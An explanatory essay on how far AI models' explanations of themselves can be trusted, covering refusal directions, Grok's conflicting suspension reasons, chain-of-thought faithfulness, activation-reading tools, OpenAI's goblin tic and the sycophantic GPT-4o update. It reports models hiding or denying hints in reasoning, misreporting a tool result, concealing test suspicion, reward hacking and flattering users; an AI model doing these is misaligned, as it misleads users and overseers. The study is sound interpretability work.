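Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each model's activations that largely controlled refusal, across 13 open chat models from five families with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They found it by comparing each model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. Strengthening the direction made models refuse ordinary requests from a set of 100. Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models had previously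 refused. This applies the change-one-factor test inside the model, which gives much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

One of their examples also shows why a model's stated reason for refusing shouldn't be accepted without checking. They strengthened the refusal direction in Google's Gemma 7B and asked it for three physical benefits of yoga. It declined, saying that yoga can strain the body and that people shouldn't try it without guidance. The actual cause was the researchers' intervention, but a user who trusted the explanation would have looked for a safety rule about exercise.

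*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two 2025 corrections to earlier work on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. An investigator who finds that a model represented a request as harmful therefore still has to explain why it refused.

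Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, not all of them related to safety. These included refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't perform. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly different.

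Strengthening almost any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that the model isn't human. The style of a refusal is therefore some evidence of the kind of reason behind it, though it doesn't show what in the prompt triggered it.

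Joad and colleagues also suppressed the direction for safety refusals. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities, so something else must contribute to those refusals. The three models had about 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers make no claim about much larger ones.

Son and colleagues found something similar when they compared knowledge and safety refusals. Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%.

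A probe may therefore detect that a model is about to refuse without showing the developer why. The results also come from unusually clear cases. Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which reduced 269 sets to 213. This procedure tends to remove borderline requests, such as Quick's question about saponin.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer fit the single-direction account less well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that accounts for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Yang and colleagues, who tested only one small DeepSeek model, found that its refusals depended on both its activations and its written reasoning. The 2024 finding still looks like a good approximation for the ordinary chat models it covered, but it may not hold for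 the reasoning models that many people now use.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar people. The model answered "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers concluded that Claude declines by default and answers when internal features associated with familiar people suppress that default. When they switched on those features for Batkin, Claude made up a sport for him. Such tracing depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the features. If the account is right, though, a model may invent facts about a person when the name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has little other information about them.

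### Stopping a false answer and correcting the model

A refusal would have been better for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. It is not known whether the mechanism Anthropic found in Claude also produced ChatGPT's answer.

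Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. He then went to noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, which filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. In the complaint, noyb (2025) relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine.

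By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. OpenAI had given it web search, and it now looked people up when users asked about them. Search changes the model's input but not its weights, so the model might still produce the story with search turned off. Testing this would require putting the original question to the original model many times without search. But OpenAI has retired its early ChatGPT models, and if one of those answered Holmen, only OpenAI could still run the test.

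A blocklist would leave the weights unchanged too. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this isn't enough, because the GDPR covers the data a company processes internally as well as the data it shows to users. It also points out that OpenAI trains on users' chats by default, so the false story could have become training data.

OpenAI's account of its models makes deleting the story hard to define. The company told the Canadian regulators that a model doesn't store copies of its training data. Training spreads the influence of each example across billions of weights, and OpenAI has no record of which example changed which weight. If so, there may be no stored sentence about Holmen to erase, only a tendency to produce false sentences when somebody types his name. Further training might weaken that tendency, but verifying that it has gone is difficult.

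The Canadian regulators largely accepted this. They thought it might be almost impossible for OpenAI to guarantee that a known falsehood would never reappear, and that blocking might be the only workable alternative. But they still found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly because it acts only when it can verify that the information is about the person asking. That may be impossible for someone with a common name. Blocking a common name also causes problems because it affects everyone who has that name, as in the Mayer case.

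Blocking can also remove too much about one person. In an earlier noyb complaint from April 2024, a public figure wanted ChatGPT to stop giving the wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. By 2026 the company could block a single detail about a public figure. It can also respond to a correction request by prompting ChatGPT to search the web whenever someone asks about that person. The federal privacy commissioner decided that these measures, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, now give people an adequate way to have outputs corrected.

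That conclusion is more convincing for well-known people than for someone like Holmen. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5-Thinking had a hallucination rate of 1.0% when it wrote biographies with web search and 3.7% without it, but the subjects were notable people. A search for a private person may return little or nothing, and the commissioner acknowledged that ChatGPT doesn't always search.

A blocklist supports only a narrow exclusion claim. At best, OpenAI could show that a particular name doesn't appear in ChatGPT. The API didn't block the same names in 2024, so the claim wouldn't have covered other companies' products built on the same model. It also wouldn't cover a false story that identified Holmen by his town and family without naming him.

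Holmen's complaint is still undecided. noyb's case page listed it as pending 20 months after filing, with no new entry since 30 June 2025. By then Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that it was still handling the case in October 2026. According to the article, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented its story about Holmen as fact and mixed in true details, which helps his case. If the story counts as personal data, the Irish regulator would have to decide whether it is enough that ChatGPT no longer produces it, or whether OpenAI must also change the model.

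## Grok's accounts of its own suspension: asking a model to explain itself

The users who puzzled over David Mayer's name had to work out the cause from the outside. Another approach is to ask the chatbot, as many people did in August 2025 with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X.

On Monday 11 August, X briefly suspended Grok's account. When it came back, users asked Grok why it had been suspended. One answer cited Grok's statement that Israel and the US "are committing genocide in Gaza". Another, quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?*, cited X's rules on hateful conduct and "responses seen as antisemitic". The news site BOOM found different reasons in other languages. In French, Grok wrote that users had reported it for quoting statistics on homicide and race, and in Portuguese it suggested "bugs or mass reports". NDTV also quotes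 an answer in which Grok wrote that it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot showing the suspension was fake.

*Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), an AFP report in The Standard, states that nobody gave an official explanation for the suspension, although Gizmodo reports that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". X's press team did not immediately answer The Hill. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

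Musk's comment confirms that the suspension happened, so Grok's denial was false. Several of Grok's other answers could all be true. For example, posts about Gaza might have drawn many complaints, and an automated system might have wrongly suspended the account in response, which Musk could fairly call a dumb error. Neither X nor Musk has identified the posts or said what the error was.

### Why a model can answer without knowing

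X's records would show which rule or fault led to the suspension and which employee or program acted. Suspending an account doesn't change the model's weights, so Grok would have had access to the reason only if xAI had put it in the system prompt or a search had returned it. Grok can search posts on X, where users were already guessing at the reason, which may be why its answers resembled the rumours. Only xAI could check this, by looking up what each answer was based on.

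A language model can answer a question even when it lacks the facts. In the text it learned from, a question such as "why were you suspended?" is usually followed by a reason, and later training favours answers that people find helpful. Grok also had plenty of material for a believable reason. Its false denial mentioned a real episode from July 2025, when it had posted offensive content.

Each reply was also a separate run of the model. Unless someone supplies the earlier replies, nothing makes a new one agree with them, and chance or the language of the question can lead the model to a different explanation. The simpler explanation for five incompatible reasons from a model is that it had no information about the real one and produced five likely texts, whereas a person who gave them would probably be lying about some.

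The same problem affects more ordinary questions. A chatbot may have no record of the filter that erased its last answer, or of an update that changed its behaviour overnight.

### Three kinds of self-explanation

Grok gave its reasons for the suspension after it had happened. A model explaining its own answer is better placed, because the earlier conversation is part of its input, but it still has to write the explanation as new text. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals in 2025 also studied how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as taught in school. If the tracing is right, this explanation was plausible but did not describe how the model reached its answer.

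Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chain can help cause the answer, unlike a reason given afterwards. But the chain may omit something that influenced the answer, or support an answer the model would have given anyway. Many services show users only a summary of the chain.

A model can also report on its internal state, for example by saying that it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can compare such a report with the model's activations, or put a known state into the model and see whether it reports that state.

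### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested explanations that models write before they answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and planted a cue in the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

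This change-one-factor test shows that the cue affected the answers, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. One hint presented the answer as something the model had obtained through unauthorised access, and Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

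Some chains of thought even deny that there is a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

A larger experiment, *Lie to Me* (2026), shows how much the results depend on definitions. It put 498 questions to 12 models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The researchers used two classification systems to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged or referred to the hint.

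Each model answered the plain question only once, and models sometimes change their answers by chance, so some of the 10,276 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, a chain of thought that left out the hint would have been faithful, and counting mentions would understate faithfulness. Counting mentions can also overstate it, because a model can mention a hint but wrongly say that it made no difference, and the count would still treat that answer as faithful.

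Newer models also fail to mention things that influenced their answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without a system prompt, it always gave one. When they added a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. But the effect changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API, so an outside expert with ordinary access couldn't have confirmed it.

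A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a task needs many steps, the model may have to write out much of its work, and its chain of thought then reveals more than these experiments suggest. That advantage is shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that it is harder to tell what GPT-6 Astra is doing from its chain of thought than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

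### Evidence that models can report on themselves

The best evidence that models can report on their own internal states comes from experiments that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In the capital letters case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. Nothing in the conversation mentioned capitals, so the model can't have got this from the text.

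At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that models can do this "sometimes". The result refutes the view that a model's statements about itself are always guesses based on text, but the ability is far too unreliable for anyone to trust a single report.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Claude seems to have used its earlier internal state to answer, but the reason it gave was still false.

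Other researchers train models to describe themselves better. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately, although nobody had trained it to state them. Further training on correct self-descriptions made its reports more accurate, including for choices the experiment had not taught it to make.

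Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce correct descriptions of a model's computations, then trained models to generate such descriptions. Models generally described their own computations better than other models did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. Both approaches need cases where the researchers already know the right answer, which they usually don't in a contested case.

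### Translating activations into text

An investigator with access to a model's activations can ask a second model to read them instead of asking the first model to explain itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An investigator might ask whether the model is aware that someone is testing it. The oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods on tests that simulate an audit.

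Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists three kinds of task: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, yes/no classification, and predicting the words before or after the activation. Outside those cases, an oracle may guess from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An oracle's stated confidence is also unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it does not reflect the uncertainty visible in the oracle's own activations.

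Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, avoid asking a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation *h* (the list of numbers at one layer and one token) and writes a short text *z* about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training reduces the average squared error between the original and the rebuilt activation:

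L = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic says nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. It measures accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

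An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which the text means something different from what a person reads. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it probably relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

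An NLA's text may also sound like a train of thought partly because its verbaliser learned from another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

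NLAs also produce false statements. Given a text about Korean history, one NLA named a historical source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the input was substantial and did not fall with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Both patterns come from claims about the input text, which a reader can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model believes.

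The researchers therefore look for independent support. They edited one explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", turned the difference into a change in the activations, and applied it while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. The model's rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that, well before replying, the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, searched for such data and found it.

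One of their cases bears directly on intent. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method, which traces the effects of internal features, supported this. The text also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave the false report. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive, but their conclusion about intent rests on the NLA alone.

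They also used NLAs to find cases in which Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't write this. They read the NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. More realistic prompts tended to lower the figure. On an evaluation about blackmail, however, the NLA found less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, so a negative result can't establish that the model suspected nothing.

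Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to read the model's activations rather than ask it afterwards whether the conversation was a test, although asking would take less work. The model's answer may draw on clues in the full conversation that it missed at the time, and the answer may not be honest. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less material from which to draw further conclusions, though the researchers accept that it could still do so.

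Seven months after that paper, Lindsey gave a mixed assessment of such tools. Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to explain models completely, but this has proved difficult, and the team has turned to safety work that should produce useful results within 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving workable, and the company already runs monitors based on it in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Lindsey also sees a growing need for forensic work on misbehaviour, including models' attacks on real computer systems, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

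### What a self-explanation can support

A user can treat a model's explanation of itself as a hypothesis and test it. A quick first check is to ask again in a new conversation. Conflicting answers, like Grok's, show that the model is an unreliable source on the question. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the model can repeat the same mistake. To test an explanation that a particular word caused a refusal, the user can remove the word and try the request several times. Users could not test Grok's reasons this way, because only X could repeat or undo its decision to suspend the account.

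A regulator may have to decide what it means when a chain of thought doesn't mention an improper influence. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that such an influence changed the answer. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, it stays silent in 75% of the cases where one was at work. Even if it is always silent in the other cases, the probability falls only to

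0.75 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 43%

A company that relies on a chain of thought because it mentions no improper influence should supply the full chain. It should also report how often the same model version's chain of thought mentions influences similar to the suspected one when they affect its output. If the chain does mention an improper influence, the regulator has a much better lead to test.

In court, Grok's posts would be good evidence of what Grok published but very poor evidence of why X suspended its account. X's moderation log, or testimony from whoever restored the account, would be far stronger evidence of the reason. Even if X's records confirmed one of Grok's answers by showing that a complaint about a Gaza post had led to the suspension, that answer would add almost nothing to the evidence from the records.

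A reading of activations could support a claim about what a model represented when it acted, provided the other side's expert can repeat it with the same weights and tool. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a record longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A party could present only the few passages that suit its case, so the court would also need to know who chose them, and the opponent should be able to choose others.

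## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a habit to a training reward

In early 2026, ChatGPT's replies kept mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations. One user, pants2, complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word had appeared in almost every conversation since the GPT-5.4 update. The replies to this user included warnings about "legal goblins" and about exclusions hiding "like little goblins".

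Asking ChatGPT why it had the habit would have been little use, because a model has no record of the scores it received in training. OpenAI has such records, and its *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward signal designed to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality.

### From a complaint to a reward

The investigation began after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

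*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and requires repeated observations in comparable contexts to identify one. OpenAI's count made it unlikely that a few people had simply started noticing an ordinary word everywhere. But a rise after a launch is only a correlation, since users might also have started asking about different things. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate, and it wasn't alarmed at the time.

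The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting. A user who chose Nerdy got a system prompt that told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. All other traffic accounted for 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is

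(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Suppose 100,000 responses mention goblins 300 times. The 2,500 Nerdy responses contain 200 of those mentions, or 80 per thousand responses. The other 97,500 contain 100, or about 1 per thousand. The total of 300 is invented, but any total gives the same ratio between the two rates.

OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't just following an internet trend, because a trend would have shown up more evenly across settings. The ratio of 78 doesn't explain why Nerdy responses were different. The Nerdy prompt encourages whimsy, and OpenAI accepts that this explains part of the habit. The training behind the setting could also be a cause, and so could the people who choose it, if they talk about fantasy games more than others do.

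Running the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would separate the prompt's effect from differences between the users who chose it and those who didn't. OpenAI reports no such test, but it did something similar when it retired the personality in mid-March, after which goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users kept asking ChatGPT similar questions, the setting must have caused many of the mentions, and not just attracted users who liked goblins.

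OpenAI already suspected its personality training, so it next examined the rewards from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's own answers. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

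Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that creatures appeared more often in tasks where every answer scored well. Chance is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. A reward unrelated to creatures would favour them in about half the datasets, and in 16 or more out of 21 only about once in 75 tries. That would be good evidence that the reward favoured creatures if OpenAI already suspected it, but weaker evidence if the company had picked the most striking result from dozens of rewards.

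The audit doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Someone could check by replacing "goblin" with "problem" and scoring the answer again. Either way, training could make the word more common, because reinforcement learning tends to make everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't affect the score.

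None of this explained the third of goblin mentions that came from outside Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit was not confined to the prompt. A habit can spread to all responses and still be heavily concentrated in one group of them. If both of the invented rates above had doubled, for example, Nerdy responses would have 16 goblins per hundred and the others 2 per thousand, and the ratio would still be 78.

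This last step shows only a correlation. Another reward, or something in the training data, could have raised both rates. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would settle this. OpenAI doesn't report doing so, and says only that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from Nerdy training. Taken together, though, the steps make that by far the most likely explanation.

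### How a rewarded habit spreads

A model uses the same weights whichever personality the user picks. Training that makes creature metaphors more likely under the Nerdy prompt changes those weights, so it can also affect answers given without that prompt. Keeping goblins out of those other answers would require training that discouraged them there, which nobody had thought to do.

Text written by the model can then reinforce the habit. Companies often reuse answers generated during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If a good answer mentions a goblin, the model learns to imitate that too. It then mentions goblins more often, and some of those mentions may end up in the next set of examples.

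OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the loop could have operated, but not how much it contributed, because OpenAI published neither a count nor a comparison with ordinary text. Tracing a particular use of "goblin" to specific training texts would be a separate and harder task.

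Researchers have seen a rewarded style spread in other kinds of training. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write small software tools. Early in training, tools with helper functions passed more tests and so earned higher rewards. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helpers but no longer giving any function the name that the tool's description required. This showed little in the overall reward, and the researchers could see it only in a separate count of mismatched names, much as OpenAI could see its problem only after someone counted mentions of goblins.

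Both cases resemble reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

The reward probably strengthened a habit that already existed. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger, searched an old chat history and found "gremlin" in a November 2024 conversation with GPT-4o and "goblin" in March 2025. Both are well before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started before it noticed. One person's chats can't show how common the words were. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so a rare older habit would fit OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI doesn't explain where that older habit came from, or why its Nerdy reward favoured creatures.

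### What an outsider could repeat

One outsider who looked for the cause reached the wrong conclusion. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten runs per prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against a side effect of training and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes trigger the habit.

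The prompts were poorly suited to revealing the habit, because ChatGPT was using goblins as metaphors in longer explanations and most of the tests asked for a single word. Ten runs are also too few, since a word that appears in one answer in a hundred will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time.

Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had much better data. It plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models in its own traffic and confirmed the phenomenon, but its data could not show what had happened in training. The later steps of the investigation need material that only OpenAI holds:

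| Aim | What it takes | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the habit grew | Many comparable conversations with each model version | Anyone, while the old versions remain available |
| Separate the Nerdy prompt from its users | The same requests with and without the full prompt | Outsiders in part, since OpenAI published the prompt with gaps |
| Audit the rewards | Answers written during training, with their scores | OpenAI, or an auditor it admits |
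| Track the spread | Samples from the model at successive stages of training | OpenAI, or an auditor it admits |
| Prove that the reward was the cause | Two training runs that differ only in that reward | OpenAI, though others could test the mechanism on a small open model |

For the first of these aims, outsiders could borrow a method from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new answers show an unwanted behaviour. OpenAI also tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent traffic. An error of that size could easily hide a 52% rise in mentions of gremlins, but not a 78-fold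 difference.

### Whether the repair worked

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Without the reward, training no longer directly strengthens the habit, and filtering the data removes examples from which a model could relearn it.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the system prompt had not removed the habit that GPT-5.5 inherited from earlier models and their training data.

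Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). Like ChatGPT's blocklist of names, the instruction could support an exclusion claim only about the product that contains it. It is also the easiest part of the repair for outsiders to test, because OpenAI published a command that removes it. Anyone with Codex could run the same tasks with and without the instruction and count the references to creatures.

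OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses simulated deployment to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed content such as harassment, but the forecast doesn't cover verbal habits. There seems to be no public count of how often GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models mention goblins, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix lasted.

As an update record, the April account gives dates, reasons and changes, but it includes no test of a model trained after the repair. Even if such a test found no goblins, the model could still have other tics, because a filter based on a list of words misses any word not on the list. OpenAI found the raccoons and pigeons only when it looked further.

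### The flattering update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an entire update because of a habit it had trained into a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet".

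OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

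Restoring the old version reversed every change at once. If the flattery then stopped, as OpenAI indicates, that is strong evidence that the update caused it, but no evidence about which part did. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes, because testing them one at a time could miss an effect that appeared only when they were combined. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no measurements of the rewards. In the goblin investigation, it identified a specific reward and gave figures, but had no equally clean reversal to confirm that the reward was the cause.

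OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the 2025 launch, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

The A/B tests judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained that version to earn better ratings. A flattering model would probably do well on such a test, and adding more users would not have fixed this. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

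OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done for this update.

The goblins spread after OpenAI made these promises, and again people noticed the problem before routine measurements detected it. A test for sycophancy wouldn't detect a habit of mentioning goblins. Simulated deployment is better suited to finding habits nobody has thought to test for, because it produces realistic answers that an auditor can search for anything unusual. In OpenAI's study of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, forecasts for known kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of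 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. OpenAI says the method would also have exposed a new problem in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search.

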